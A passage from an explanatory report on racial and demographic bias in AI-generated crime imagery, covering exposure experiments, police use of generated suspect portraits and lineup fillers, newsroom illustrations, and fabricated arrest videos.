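| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

The share of choices that went to white men rose by 5.8 percentage points in the exposed group and fell by 1.1 in the control group. The difference between these changes is about 7 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13; effect size d = 0.46). A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task gave similar results.

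An effect of 7 points is noticeable for such brief exposure, but it moved viewers only part of the way toward the generator's mix. Their choice of white men rose from 32% to 38%, about a ninth of the way to the 85% in the pictures. Glickman and Sharot also found a partial effect in a task about moving dots. A biased algorithm overestimated the share of dots moving right by about 25 points, and people who worked with it shifted their own estimates by about 2. Participants also underestimated the algorithm's influence on them.

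The manager experiment has two weaknesses as a guide to crime images. Participants knew the pictures were supposed to show financial managers before they answered a question about financial managers, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. The comparison images were also fractals rather than a balanced set of managers, so the experiment shows that the skewed pictures had an effect, but not how much a more varied set would have reduced it.

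*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports another experiment, a preregistered survey. Its results suggest that seeing inclusive sets of generated faces can reduce people's racial and gender biases, while seeing non-inclusive sets can increase them. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no difference. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024) reports similar results for images from popular culture.

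It is unclear what an inclusive set of crime images would look like, because adding Black faces to pictures of burglars makes the set more varied without showing anyone in a respected role.

The mix of available pictures can also affect which ones people choose. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. Participants made fewer biased choices when the researchers reduced the amount of stereotypical AI content. Making people aware of stereotypes was not enough to stop them from choosing ones that seemed harmless. Awareness might work better for images of crime, since few people would call a racial stereotype about burglars harmless. However, people could easily overlook the stereotype in a picture of a muscular male officer.

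### Effects on how people judge real candidates

Decisions about real people are the outcome with the most serious consequences. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether generated faces affect such decisions, though in hiring rather than crime. In the experiment, 570 US adults assessed applicants for a job as a customer success associate.

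Everyone rated the same four applicants first. The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. Each group saw eight profiles with either ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces. All three groups also saw the same twelve real candidates, mixed in with the eight profiles. The written qualifications were also the same across groups, so any difference between groups in the ratings of the twelve had to come from the other faces or from chance.

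| Ratings of the same twelve candidates | After ordinary photographs | After AI-generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced to an interview | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Hireability | Baseline | 0.15 points lower |
| Trustworthiness | Baseline | 0.17 points lower |

All three differences were statistically significant, though two only narrowly. Retouched photographs had almost no effect, and 78.2% of the real candidates advanced.

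Alvero and colleagues deliberately chose AI-generated faces that earlier raters had found very attractive, with an average rating of 5.75 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for the real faces. Ordinary AI output might therefore have a smaller effect. The generated faces also looked more polished and had a different demographic mix, so the experiment doesn't show which feature lowered the ratings, and the retouching was too mild to settle the question.

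Glickman and Sharot's participants chose more white men after seeing pictures of many white managers. In the hiring experiment, participants instead seem to have judged real people less favorably by comparison with the pictures. Generated pictures of offenders could have both kinds of effect. Seeing many menacing Black burglars might make viewers think that more burglars are Black, but also make an ordinary Black suspect look harmless by comparison. An experiment that measured only one of these outcomes could misrepresent the harm.

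The paper's audit of 27 generators covers attractiveness, a trait that crime audits don't measure. Under both of its main automated measures, every generator drew people described as white as more attractive than people described as Black. Earlier research that Alvero and colleagues cite links attractiveness to more favourable treatment in criminal sentencing. A set of images with equal numbers of Black and white suspects could therefore still favour the white suspects.

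### Ratings of generated police officers

*AI-generated human stimuli for experimental social science*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, tests how people see AI-generated police officers. It does not test what happens after people have seen many of them. The researchers created 72 officer profiles, three for each of the 24 combinations of four races, two genders and three body types. A nationally representative sample of 513 US adults made 2,565 evaluations, an average of five per person.

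Participants accurately recognised each officer's intended race, gender and build, and reliably noticed when only one of these changed. This supports the audits because it suggests that viewers and researchers agree about who appears in a clear generated portrait. They may agree less about images made from under-specified prompts, since the officers in this experiment were designed to be easy to classify.

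Build affected how competent and in control the officers seemed. Muscular officers got better ratings, and heavy officers got worse ones on several measures. Ratings of warmth differed by gender, as earlier research would predict. The study does not establish whether an officer's race affects the ratings.

The results suggest that a default toward muscular officers could flatter the police even if the racial mix matched official figures. But participants rated the officer they were shown, and the study did not test whether seeing a series of muscular officers changes trust in real police or makes a heavier officer seem less competent.

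### The missing experiment

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have shown people AI-generated pictures of offenders in different racial mixes and then measured their beliefs or decisions about crime. The news experiments connect a suspect's race to attitudes, and Glickman and Sharot connect generated pictures to beliefs about a job.

*Looking more criminal* is the closest experiment. Participants saw computer-generated Black and white faces that varied in how criminal they looked, each paired with a violent or nonviolent crime, and made judgements like those in the legal system. The experiment tests how a person's face affects judgements about that person, not whether a skewed set of faces changes how viewers judge someone else. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, studied how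 an AI-generated report affects people's memory of a domestic-violence incident, but they used text rather than images.

A direct test could use 40 generated burglary scenes, each in two versions that differ only in the burglar's apparent race. One group of participants would see mostly Black burglars, another an equal mix and a third mostly white burglars. A fourth group would see the same people as the first, but shopping or walking a dog. Researchers would need this group to tell whether an effect came from seeing Black people as burglars or just from seeing more Black people.

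Afterwards, all participants would estimate how many of every 100 people arrested for burglary are Black, with a payment for accuracy to discourage answers that merely repeat the pictures. They would then answer questions about sentencing and racial attitudes. Finally, they would read an ambiguous case file with a photograph of either a Black or a white suspect and rate the likelihood of guilt. The effect on this last outcome would be

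(guilt rating for Black suspect − guilt rating for white suspect) after the skewed set − the same difference after the balanced set.

A positive result would mean that the skewed pictures had widened the gap in how guilty Black and white suspects seemed. Measuring the gap matters because pictures of burglars might make all suspects seem guiltier, and researchers using a simple average would mistake that for racial bias.

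Such a test would need more people than the manager experiment. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly 16/d² people, where d is the effect size. That is about 76 people for an effect as large as Glickman and Sharot's 0.46, but 400 for an effect of 0.2. Measuring the gap between Black and white suspects would require still more, because it divides each group in two. Researchers should also repeat the questions a week or more later, since Glickman and Sharot did not establish how long their effect lasts.

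Matched pictures would isolate race, but they would omit other parts of a generator's default, which can include a scowl or a dark alley. A second version could use unedited output from a current model, though the result might depend heavily on which model is used. The older Stable Diffusion models that drew mostly dark-skinned inmates could shift estimates in the opposite direction from a model like DALL-E 3, whose criminals were mostly white.

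The same design could work for pictures of victims. Dukes and Gaither (2017) cite studies finding that news media show Black people as victims less often than white people, and argue that repeated exposure may lead viewers to see white people as the typical victims and to take minority victims less seriously. To test this, researchers could vary the race of victims in generated images, then measure how much participants sympathize with or blame a real victim in a separate case.

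## Generated faces in police investigations

A picture of "a burglar" in an article may leave viewers with a vague idea about burglars, but police who publish a generated face in an appeal are asking viewers to look for a man with that face. Any feature the software invented can lead police to someone who happens to have it. Inventing a suspect's race is especially harmful because it rules out, or points to, a large part of the population.

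### From a partial description to a face

For a lineup experiment in *On the advantages of using AI-generated images of filler faces*, Bell, Menne and colleagues (2024) described one culprit as a slim young white man with no beard and dark-brown hair of medium length. That would still sound complete without the word "white", and a witness who saw a robber from behind at dusk might well leave it out.

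When a witness's description doesn't mention a robber's race, an image generator still has to give the photorealistic portrait a skin tone. It also adds a nose and a jaw that the witness never mentioned. If an officer includes "robbery suspect" in the prompt, those words may change the face too. Some older versions of Stable Diffusion gave offenders darker skin, while most of the criminals DALL-E 3 generated were white.

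Suppose police post the portrait and a caller says it looks like a neighbour. Officers compare the two and see a strong resemblance, but that resemblance may rest entirely on features the software added. If the witness has also seen the portrait, they may later pick the neighbour out of a lineup because they remember the portrait rather than the robber.

Diversity injection doesn't solve this problem. The chance that the portrait shows the right race is

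match = Σ pᵢ qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that the robber belongs to group i and qᵢ is the chance that the generator draws someone from that group. Suppose the robber has a 50% chance of being white, a 30% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being Asian. A generator that always draws white men is right half the time. One that reproduces those odds is right 38% of the time, and one with an equal split is right 33% of the time.

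More variety therefore makes this portrait less likely to be right, though it spreads the errors across groups. The generator that always draws white men would never help find a Black robber, and one that always drew Black men would direct suspicion at them in every case. If neither the witness nor any footage can supply the robber's race, the honest course is to leave it out by using a written appeal instead of a photorealistic face, which can't omit it.

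### Suspect portraits

In December 2022, the developers Artur Fortunato and Filipe Reynaud built a program called Forensic Sketch AI-rtist at a hackathon. It sent a user's description of a suspect to DALL-E 2, which returned a realistic portrait. *Developers Created AI to Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified* (Xiang, 2023) reports that they wanted to shorten the two to three hours that a police sketch usually takes. They told Xiang that they had not released the program and had no active users, so it illustrates a design rather than police practice.

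Slashdot's *Developers Created AI To Generate Police Sketches. Experts Are Horrified* quotes two objections from Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The first is that people remember faces as wholes, so a portrait assembled from separate features can look very different from the culprit. The second is that the portrait may replace the witness's hazy memory, a problem Lynch expects realistic portraits to make worse. Older kits that build a face from separate parts have the first problem too, but their results look less like photographs.

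Police in Goodyear, Arizona, have used AI-generated faces of suspects in real cases. Officer Mike Bonasera interviews the witness, sketches the suspect by hand and has ChatGPT turn the sketch into a photorealistic face. According to KJZZ's *Goodyear is one of the first police departments to use AI* (2025), the idea grew out of a social media trend. Bonasera put one of his drawings into the software, and the result made his "jaw drop".

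The department had released two such faces by December 2025. One, released in April, showed a man suspected of grabbing a girl, who then escaped. The other showed a man suspected of firing a gun in November. Bryan Schwartz, a law professor who studies AI in policing, knew of no other US department doing this, according to PetaPixel's *Arizona Police Department Start Releasing AI-Generated Image of Suspects* (2025).

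Bonasera uses AI-generated pictures mainly to attract attention. He says most people would ignore a pencil drawing today, and that the April picture brought a "deluge of tips". He also makes the pictures with the witness present, and says the added detail helps witnesses clarify what they remember. These reasons appear in *Ariz. Police Department Using Artificial Intelligence-Generated Images to Help Catch Suspects* (2025), a trade-press summary of a Washington Post report.

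Neither of the Goodyear police's AI-generated suspect portraits had led to an arrest when the department spoke to Phoenix New Times for *Goodyear police are using AI for suspect sketches. Experts have doubts*. The number of tips a portrait brings in measures how many people looked at it, not how accurate it is. If a portrait shows the wrong race, more tips are worse because officers have to check more innocent people.

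The software has to add details that a pencil sketch lacks, such as pores and often a definite skin colour, so a department spokesperson's claim that it "just sharpens the final product" understates what it does. Witnesses can correct a skin tone that looks wrong, but this safeguard helps much less when they didn't see the suspect clearly, because they can't check a feature they don't remember. Showing a detailed face during the interview could therefore help a witness remember or give them a false memory, and two unsolved cases can't show which happened.

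Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told the newspaper that a sketch's lack of detail is an advantage. A memory of a stranger may not support more detail. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union worries more about a picture with "six subtle differences" that together amount to a different person than about one that is badly wrong, because people would notice the latter. He also objects to running sketches through face-recognition software, as some police do. The software looks for the closest match to whatever face it receives, so invented features count as much as remembered ones.

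Goodyear's first picture showed a white man with a thick brown moustache. Phoenix New Times pointed out that he looked a lot like an AI-generated action figure of Bonasera that the department had posted the day before. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but it illustrates how easily a generated suspect can look like an innocent man. The Goodyear cases are evidence only of invented detail, not of demographic error, because nobody outside the investigations can say what the real suspects looked like.

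A Canadian case raised the question of race more directly, though it didn't involve a prompt. In 2022, police in Edmonton published a face that software had predicted from a suspect's DNA. They took it down after a public outcry and apologised, according to The Sun's *Cops forced to apologize over AI that created 'racist' suspect image* (2022). Enyinnah Okere, a senior official in the police service, acknowledged that the technology raised concerns about "profiling of a marginalized group", as reported in The New American's *Police Using DNA to Generate AI Images of Suspects*. DNA carries information about ancestry, so the face was not a generator's default. But many people share an ancestry, and a single detailed face can make traits common to a large group look like a description of one person.

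### Sharpening poor footage

Investigators often have a picture of the culprit that is too small or blurred to use. Software can make it sharper, but it can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. Enlarging a face 60 times in each direction turns every original pixel into 3,600 new ones, and the software has to fill in most of them.

PULSE, which researchers at Duke University released in 2020, does this openly. It relies on StyleGAN, a program that turns a list of numbers, z, into a realistic face, G(z). PULSE starts with some z, shrinks the resulting face and compares it with the blurred original. It then adjusts z until

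shrink(G(z)) ≈ blurred picture.

Very different faces can match the same low-resolution image when shrunk, because shrinking removes most of what distinguishes them. The face PULSE returns depends on the faces StyleGAN tends to produce and on where the search starts. In that sense PULSE has a demographic default, much like an image generator given an under-specified prompt, except that its input is a small number of pixels.

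In June 2020, someone gave a tool based on PULSE a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man, as Vice reported in *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem*. The demographic error is indisputable because the original is known to show Obama. PULSE also tended to turn some other dark faces white, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

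Critics disagreed about the cause. Many blamed the photographs used to train StyleGAN. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed PULSE's search method, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. By starting from different random points, he got more non-white faces from the same blurred picture and the same StyleGAN model. His test shows that StyleGAN could generate such faces but PULSE's method often failed to find them. The training data may still have contributed by making white faces easier to find. Klingemann's version would also have given an investigator several conflicting faces with no way to choose between them.

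According to SciTechDaily, the researchers had warned that PULSE could not identify people or turn an unrecognisable security-camera picture into a clear image of a real person. Duke Today's *Artificial intelligence makes blurry faces look more 60 times sharper* (2020) said more mildly that the portraits "might differ subtly from the real person", but in Obama's case the difference was obvious.

The sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered image online to help identify people connected with a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway, then took the image down. In September 2026, Sheriff Drew Robinson announced that the office would stop using AI to enhance suspect photos (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*).

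It is unclear what was wrong with the image, because there appears to be no published comparison with the original footage or with anyone later identified. The case therefore can't be counted as a demographic error. Even the claim that the software invented detail is inferred from how such software usually works. A change in skin tone would still be worth checking for, because Seo and colleagues found unrequested skin lightening in photo-editing tools.

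### Generated fillers in lineups

A lineup tests whether a witness recognises the suspect among several fillers, people known to be innocent. Police in many countries run lineups with photographs, and a generated face can serve as a filler because it isn't a real person's face. A lineup is fair if the suspect would stand out only to someone who remembers the culprit.

Defaulting to white faces when a prompt doesn't mention race would also affect police lineups. Suppose the suspect is Black, the witness never mentioned race, and an officer generates five fillers from the description alone. A generator that defaults to white men would make the suspect the only Black man in the lineup. An officer would probably notice that, but might miss fillers whose skin is consistently a shade or two lighter than the suspect's.

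Bell and colleagues tested whether generated fillers make a real suspect stand out in a subtler way. They showed 766 people a staged video in which four football fans attack a supporter of another team. Each person then saw four lineups of six faces. Two of the lineups included a culprit and the other two included an innocent suspect. The fillers were either photographs from a database or faces the researchers made with Adobe Photoshop 24.7 (beta). Some people saw all six faces at once and others saw them one at a time.

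These percentages come from the response counts in the paper. The column on picks covers lineups without a culprit, where every pick is a mistake. If all six faces are equally plausible, the innocent suspect should receive 16.7% of the picks.

| Lineup | Fillers | Innocent suspect picked | Innocent suspect's share of all picks | Culprit identified when present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | AI-generated | 5.5% | 11.5% | 30.3% |
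| All at once | Photographs | 9.8% | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| One at a time | AI-generated | 10.1% | 14.1% | 34.5% |
| One at a time | Photographs | 13.7% | 21.2% | 34.3% |

Witnesses picked an innocent suspect less often when the fillers were AI-generated. To separate bias from ordinary guessing, Bell and colleagues used a model in which

P(innocent suspect picked) = (1 − d) × [b + (1 − b) × g / 6].

Here d is the chance that the witness realises the culprit is absent, b is the chance that they pick the suspect because that face stands out, and g is the chance that they otherwise guess. The estimate of b was indistinguishable from zero with generated fillers and slightly above zero with photographs, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.040). Bell and colleagues call the generated lineups "perfectly fair".

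That is a good result for generated fillers, and the comparison was strict because earlier experiments had used the same photographs as examples of fair lineups. But b is a probability and can't go below zero, so the model can't detect a lineup that steers witnesses away from the suspect. In both AI conditions, witnesses picked the innocent suspects less than their fair share of the time, though this may be chance. If generated faces do attract picks, they would draw them away from guilty suspects as well as innocent ones. Witnesses identified the culprit a little less often when all the faces appeared at once, although the model showed no significant difference in how well they detected culprits.

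The researchers also gave the generator favourable conditions. They discarded faces with obvious flaws, matched colour and contrast, and showed every face at only 142 by 214 pixels, which would hide many small defects. All the fillers were young white men, and the sample prompt named their race. The experiment therefore shows that a generator can produce good fillers when the prompt specifies a white man, but it does not show what happens when the prompt leaves race out.

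Supporters expect generated fillers to help most where suitable photographs are scarce. MTLR's *Expanding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Photographic Eyewitness Lineups* (2026), a law-journal article, argues that police could generate a close match instead of settling for poor photographs, and that this would keep real people's faces out of lineups. Bell and colleagues suggest that suspects from minority groups could especially benefit, but warn that generators may do badly on features rare in their training data.

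### Fillers for Black and Asian suspects

The best demographic evidence on lineups supports that warning. In *Towards synthetic fillers for fair photo lineups*, Dörsch, Nichols and colleagues (2026) generate faces from the suspect's photograph, without a written description. Their software converts the photograph into numbers for StyleGAN2, a successor to the face generator behind PULSE. It adds random noise to the layers that seem to affect identity most, then converts the numbers back into a face. The result is meant to look like a different person of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

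The team tested this on 300 real booking photographs, with seven fillers for each, and used commercial software to judge whether each filler's ethnicity matched the suspect's. The last column shows the chance, at the new method's rates, that a witness guessing only among the faces of matching ethnicity would pick the suspect. In a fair lineup of eight, that chance would be 12.5%.

| Suspect | Matching fillers, earlier method | Matching fillers, new method | Average matches among seven, new method | Chance that a guess falls on the suspect |
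|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 99.9% | 98.1% | 6.9 | About 13% |
| Black | 17.6% | 78.9% | 5.5 | About 15% |
| Asian | 29.1% | 53.0% | 3.7 | About 21% |

A witness who guesses would pick an innocent Asian suspect well over one and a half times as often as would be fair. With the earlier method, a guessing witness would have picked an innocent Black suspect about 45% of the time. This measured demographic error arises even though the software starts from a photograph that shows the suspect's race. Dörsch and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2's unbalanced training photographs may be one cause. The judging software also makes mistakes, so some of the mismatches may be labelling errors.

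The paper gives the new method's overall match rate as 89.4%, which doesn't fit the rates for the three groups. The 300 suspects were split equally by ethnicity, so the overall rate should be about 77%. The improvement on the earlier method is still large, at about 28 percentage points instead of the reported 40.

Officers can reduce the problem by choosing among many candidates. Dörsch and colleagues generated about 50 faces per suspect and picked seven by hand for a test with 452 people. Participants found the right person about 70% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the lineups were fair. But every lineup contained the person participants had been shown, so a high success rate could mean that they remembered the face or that it stood out. Telling these explanations apart would require lineups with an innocent suspect. The study also used only one lineup for each combination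 of ethnicity and gender, so it can't establish that the method works equally well for all groups.

Dörsch and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Greenspan and Bergold that found no drawbacks to generated fillers. Like Bell and colleagues' experiment, it used white men, which may have affected how realistic the fillers looked. Biometric Update's *Study finds people believe AI-generated faces are real, especially white ones* describes a study in which 124 participants judged AI-generated white faces to be real more often than they did actual faces. If generated faces of other groups look less convincing, a real Black or Asian suspect might stand out as the only natural-looking person in the lineup.

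Research from two Australian universities found newer AI-generated faces almost impossible to tell from real ones (Gilbert, 2026, *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*). The generated faces still tend to look unusually average, and people with exceptional face-recognition skills seem to pick up on this without knowing it (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). A witness might therefore be drawn to the one real face among generated ones without being able to say why.

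Curt Carlson, a psychologist at East Texas A&M University, is studying this possibility with a $100,000 grant. The university's *Can AI Make Police Lineups Fairer?*, which announced the project in September 2026, describes two worries. A real suspect might stand out among five generated fillers, or the fillers might resemble a guilty suspect so closely that witnesses can't identify him. Carlson's team will use eye-tracking glasses to record which faces draw attention, and will run online experiments with thousands of people. The team has not reported results, and says it might advise police to avoid generated fillers.

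### Limits set by police, prosecutors and courts

Some German states forbid police to use real people's faces as lineup fillers, according to Bell and colleagues, so officers there blend or alter photographs. A decree in North Rhine-Westphalia suggests seven fillers per lineup. Generated faces would make both rules easier to follow, but an officer would still have to check that the fillers match the suspect. Dörsch and colleagues recommend that a person verify every filler.

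Goodyear's police department set its own limits on the portraits. It uses them to get leads, not as grounds for arrest, and the witness has to approve each one. Bonasera also got permission from the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which prosecutes crimes in the area. Each published portrait carries a notice that it is AI-generated and "does not depict a real person". The notice is useful, but the public can't tell from it which features the witness described. A short list beside the portrait, such as "slim, no beard, skin colour not known", would do more to stop viewers from treating an invented feature as evidence. Martin County's sheriff went further and ended the practice, though his decision binds only his own office.

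Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, expects trouble if such portraits reach a courtroom, because people understand how drawing works but not how the AI does. In *State of Washington v. Puloka* (2024), a King County judge had already refused to let the defence in a murder case show jurors a phone video sharpened with AI, because forensic video experts had not accepted the method. The ruling concerned trial evidence, so it doesn't restrict the pictures police can post when asking the public for tips.

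## Generated crime images in news and training material

A newsroom protecting a victim's identity can use an image generator to produce, in seconds, a face that matches no real person. *Pixels of Prejudice* (Elhosary, 2025) sets out the case for such pictures. They let journalists illustrate stories about abuse survivors or protesters without exposing anyone, and cover wars and disasters where photographers can't easily work. They also cost less than licensed stock photographs, which matters to small newsrooms. Le Monde, L'Équipe and Le Parisien were among the early adopters.

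A generated face can hide a victim's identity, but if the editor doesn't specify race and age, the generator fills in its own default for a victim. Using the real victim's race and age gives neighbours a clue, which could be enough to identify the person in a small town. A silhouette or loose drawing avoids both problems, so protecting anonymity is a stronger reason to use illustrations in general than to use photorealistic ones.

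Professional standards are strictest about photographs. The US National Press Photographers Association considers it "incompatible with professional practice" to alter editorial content in a way that misrepresents people or events, according to a statement quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. EFF also says many news organisations have fired staff for manipulating photographs. The standard rules out presenting a generated picture as a photograph of a crime. It doesn't settle how to handle labelled illustrations, which misrepresent no particular event but can still give readers a false idea of who commits crimes or is harmed by them.

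### DALL-E 3 as a newsroom tool

Elhosary used DALL-E 3 in August 2024 to see what images a journalist might get from it, generating four for each of 300 prompts, or 1,200 in total. The prompts covered seven topics: poverty, migration, social movements, global health, economic instability, terrorism and the Gaza war. For each topic, Elhosary started with five neutral prompts, such as "terrorist" or "hostages", and five framed prompts that described a scene, such as "police officer apprehending a terrorist". Elhosary then wrote counter-prompts to undo stereotypes in the first images.

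When the prompt left gender open, 75% of the images showed men. When it left ethnicity open, 60% showed people the coders labeled Western, 26% Arab or Middle Eastern, 10% Black and 4% Asian. These totals don't measure DALL-E 3's defaults, because 230 of the 300 prompts were counter-prompts. For example, "poor Western person" leaves gender open, so its images count toward the gender total even though the prompt specifies ethnicity. Topics that needed more follow-ups also carry more weight in the totals.

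The number of images also overstates the evidence. The four pictures for each prompt were nearly identical, so they are closer to one observation than to four. Counting each set once would still give about 156 sets of men out of 209, so the skew toward men remains large. Some of the crime results are based on far fewer sets.

Elhosary writes that pictures of terrorism "almost always" showed Arab or Middle Eastern people with aggressive expressions, in Western settings under attack. This seems inconsistent with the paper's table, which lists 16 Western and 16 Arab images for that topic. Both could be right if the attackers looked Arab and the hostages and fleeing civilians looked Western, roughly as Elhosary describes them elsewhere. But the table doesn't separate attackers from victims, and 16 near-identical images may come from only four prompts.

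The finding is still believable, because Stable Diffusion and Flux-1 produced similar images of terrorists. It is more striking in DALL-E 3 because that model's criminals were mostly white in Cordero and colleagues' test. Whatever made those criminals white apparently did not apply to the word "terrorist".

In the terrorism and Gaza pictures, men were soldiers, attackers and protectors, while women were refugees, hostages or distressed civilians. Elhosary reports this as a recurring theme but gives no count by role. This is useful evidence because few other audits address victims, but victims of war and terrorism may look different from the victims a generator would draw for a robbery. The paper doesn't report separate results for the prompt about a police officer arresting a terrorist, which could have shown whom DALL-E 3 depicts as an officer.

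The counter-prompts changed some things and left others in place.

| Picture Elhosary tried to change | What changed | What stayed or went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists, by asking for Western ones | The people looked Western | They looked less threatening, and some images still included a keffiyeh, an Arab headscarf |
| Hostages, by asking for no guns | The gun pointed downward | The gun stayed, despite repeated attempts |
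| Evacuees after a rural bombing, "ensuring diversity and inclusion" | Two people looked Western | Everyone else looked African |
| A poor Western woman, by calling her "happy" | She no longer looked distressed | Her joy looked exaggerated; "resilient" worked better |
| A poor family in a food line, by calling them "hopeful" | The family looked well groomed | Their skin became lighter and their eyes blue |

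The last result is the most worrying for crime pictures because a word with no racial meaning changed the family's apparent race. "Innocent" or "law-abiding" might have a similar effect, but Datta and colleagues' experiments with criminal-record labels can't settle this because every prompt specified a race.

Detailed prompts that explicitly described the person worked well, but general instructions about diversity sometimes produced token variety or traditional costumes. Elhosary sometimes needed four or five counter-prompts to remove one stereotype, and in other cases couldn't remove it. The study doesn't compare the counter-prompts statistically with the neutral prompts, so it gives no success rate. It also simulated newsroom work, and a real reporter on deadline may well stop at the first usable picture.

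Describing the person explicitly also requires someone to decide what a terrorist looks like. For a story about a particular attack, the editor should follow the facts, but for a story about terrorism in general there is no right answer, and the editor would probably do better to show a damaged street rather than a person.

### Fake crime and arrest videos

Outside newsrooms, people have used video generators to make videos of crimes and arrests that never happened. Published reports on these videos rarely include the prompts, so it is usually unclear whether the creator specified the people's appearance or left it to the generator.

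In many racist fakes, the creator chooses the race deliberately. *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* (Richards, 2025) collected TikTok videos for Media Matters, a progressive watchdog group. People had apparently made them with Google's Veo 3 within weeks of its release in May 2025. Several depicted Black people as criminals, often using monkeys to represent them. In a video with 14.2 million views, two white police officers are eating doughnuts when one shouts "Look! A Black one!" and fires his gun. The creator almost certainly asked for a Black target. The officers could be white by default, since Veo 3 seems to favour lighter skin, but the creator may also have requested white officers.

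Later in 2025, fake videos of Black women on food aid circulated during a US government shutdown. Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business* describes a related clip, captioned "store under attack", in which several Black women scream and pound on a door. Some platforms pay creators for reactions to their videos, so a fake can make money whether or not anyone believes it. Fox News based a story about food-aid recipients threatening to "ransack stores" entirely on AI-generated videos of Black women, according to Word In Black (2025). This is worse than a stereotyped illustration because readers would take the videos as evidence that real women had made the threats.

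AI-generated videos of invented clashes have served opposing political sides. In *Trump Supporters Are Using OpenAI’s Sora to Generate AI Videos of Soldiers*, Wilkins describes a Sora 2 clip from October 2025 in which a protester harasses a National Guard soldier and gets pepper-sprayed. The clip drew over 40 million views on Instagram. In this and similar clips, the protesters wear black and rage at officers who stay calm until they attack, so the protesters appear to be at fault regardless of anyone's race.

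Other creators reversed the roles and showed New York police confronting federal immigration agents. In *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (December 2025), Duke traced many of these clips to one creator, who had used Sora. One officer's uniform has the name "A. Hernandez" on it. The creator may have put that name in the prompt, which would have hinted at the officer's ethnicity, or Sora may have added it unprompted.

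OpenAI told Axios that Sora videos carry visible, moving watermarks. Duke found that people who repost the videos often don't keep the label, and most commenters on the pepper-spray clip didn't seem to notice its watermark. DW's *Are ICE fakes trying to drown out real videos?* (2026) found similar fakes circulating alongside real footage of federal agents killing two people in Minneapolis. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute warned DW that such fakes could undermine trust in video evidence and eyewitness accounts.

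Fabricated police videos continued to appear through 2026. Full Fact's *Videos of woman in niqab telling police ‘you can’t arrest me’* (2026) debunked clips of a supermarket arrest that several Facebook accounts had shared. Lead Stories' *FAKE Clips Of UK Police Tackling Scooter Thieves Were Made With AI* (2026) covered fabricated footage of chases in London. In December, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows ICE Officer Arresting 'Judge Nadine Achebe Coleman'* (2026) examined supposed bodycam footage of a judge's arrest at a farmers' market. South Korean police arrested a man whose fabricated bodycam videos had over 30 million views in total, according to Asia Business Daily's *Not a Police Bodycam?*.

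Generated videos also depict victims. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* reports on accounts dedicated to such clips. One had posted dozens, most featuring a "teenage girl". *Grotesque Engagement Farmers Are Using AI to Manipulate Real Arrest Footage* (Dupré, 2026) reports that some TikTok users altered footage of real arrests to show officers groping women.

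| Video | Where the demographics probably came from |
|---|---|
| White officer fires at "a Black one" | Target: requested. Officers: unknown |
| Black women pounding on a shop door | Unknown, though the stereotype may be the point |
| Black women threatening to ransack stores | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Protester pepper-sprayed by a soldier | Unknown |
| New York police arresting immigration agents | Unknown; a surname may have hinted at ethnicity |
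| Woman in a niqab refusing arrest | Her dress: probably requested. Officers: unknown |
| London police tackling scooter thieves | Unknown |
| Arrest of an invented judge | Unknown; her name may have been in the prompt |
| South Korean bodycam fakes | Unknown |
| Women and girls being strangled | Sex and age: probably requested |
| Altered footage of real arrests | The people in the original footage |

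None of these cases can be shown to result from a generator's demographic defaults. Defaults are most likely to affect the people the joke or message isn't about, such as the officers in a video about a Black suspect. The companies that run the generators could check whether defaults were involved if they have kept the prompts.

People who mean well can also create false portraits. In August 2026, posts paying tribute to two British police officers killed in a car crash included portraits that showed different men. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) found a hidden watermark indicating that someone had made them with OpenAI's tools. It is not known whether the creator described the officers, uploaded photographs or gave only their names.

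### Images from officials and campaigns

In April 2023, the Republican National Committee used AI-generated pictures in a video attacking President Biden. Bloomberg reported that one scene showed mostly white border agents catching people the ad called "illegals". The video reached close to a million people on social media. Bloomberg doesn't give the prompt or name the generator, so readers can't tell from its account whether the committee asked for white agents.

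"Mostly white" also may not be a skew. The right benchmark would be the US Border Patrol rather than local police, and many Border Patrol agents are Hispanic. A few faces that could pass as either Hispanic or white might change the result. The word "illegals" also matters, because Stable Diffusion drew brown faces for "an illegal person" in Bianchi and colleagues' 2022 test, but Bloomberg doesn't describe the people being caught in the ad.

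In January 2026, the White House altered a photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a Black civil rights lawyer whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a church in St. Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a version in which Levy Armstrong has a neutral expression. About half an hour later, the White House posted the same scene with tears running down Levy Armstrong's face, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*.

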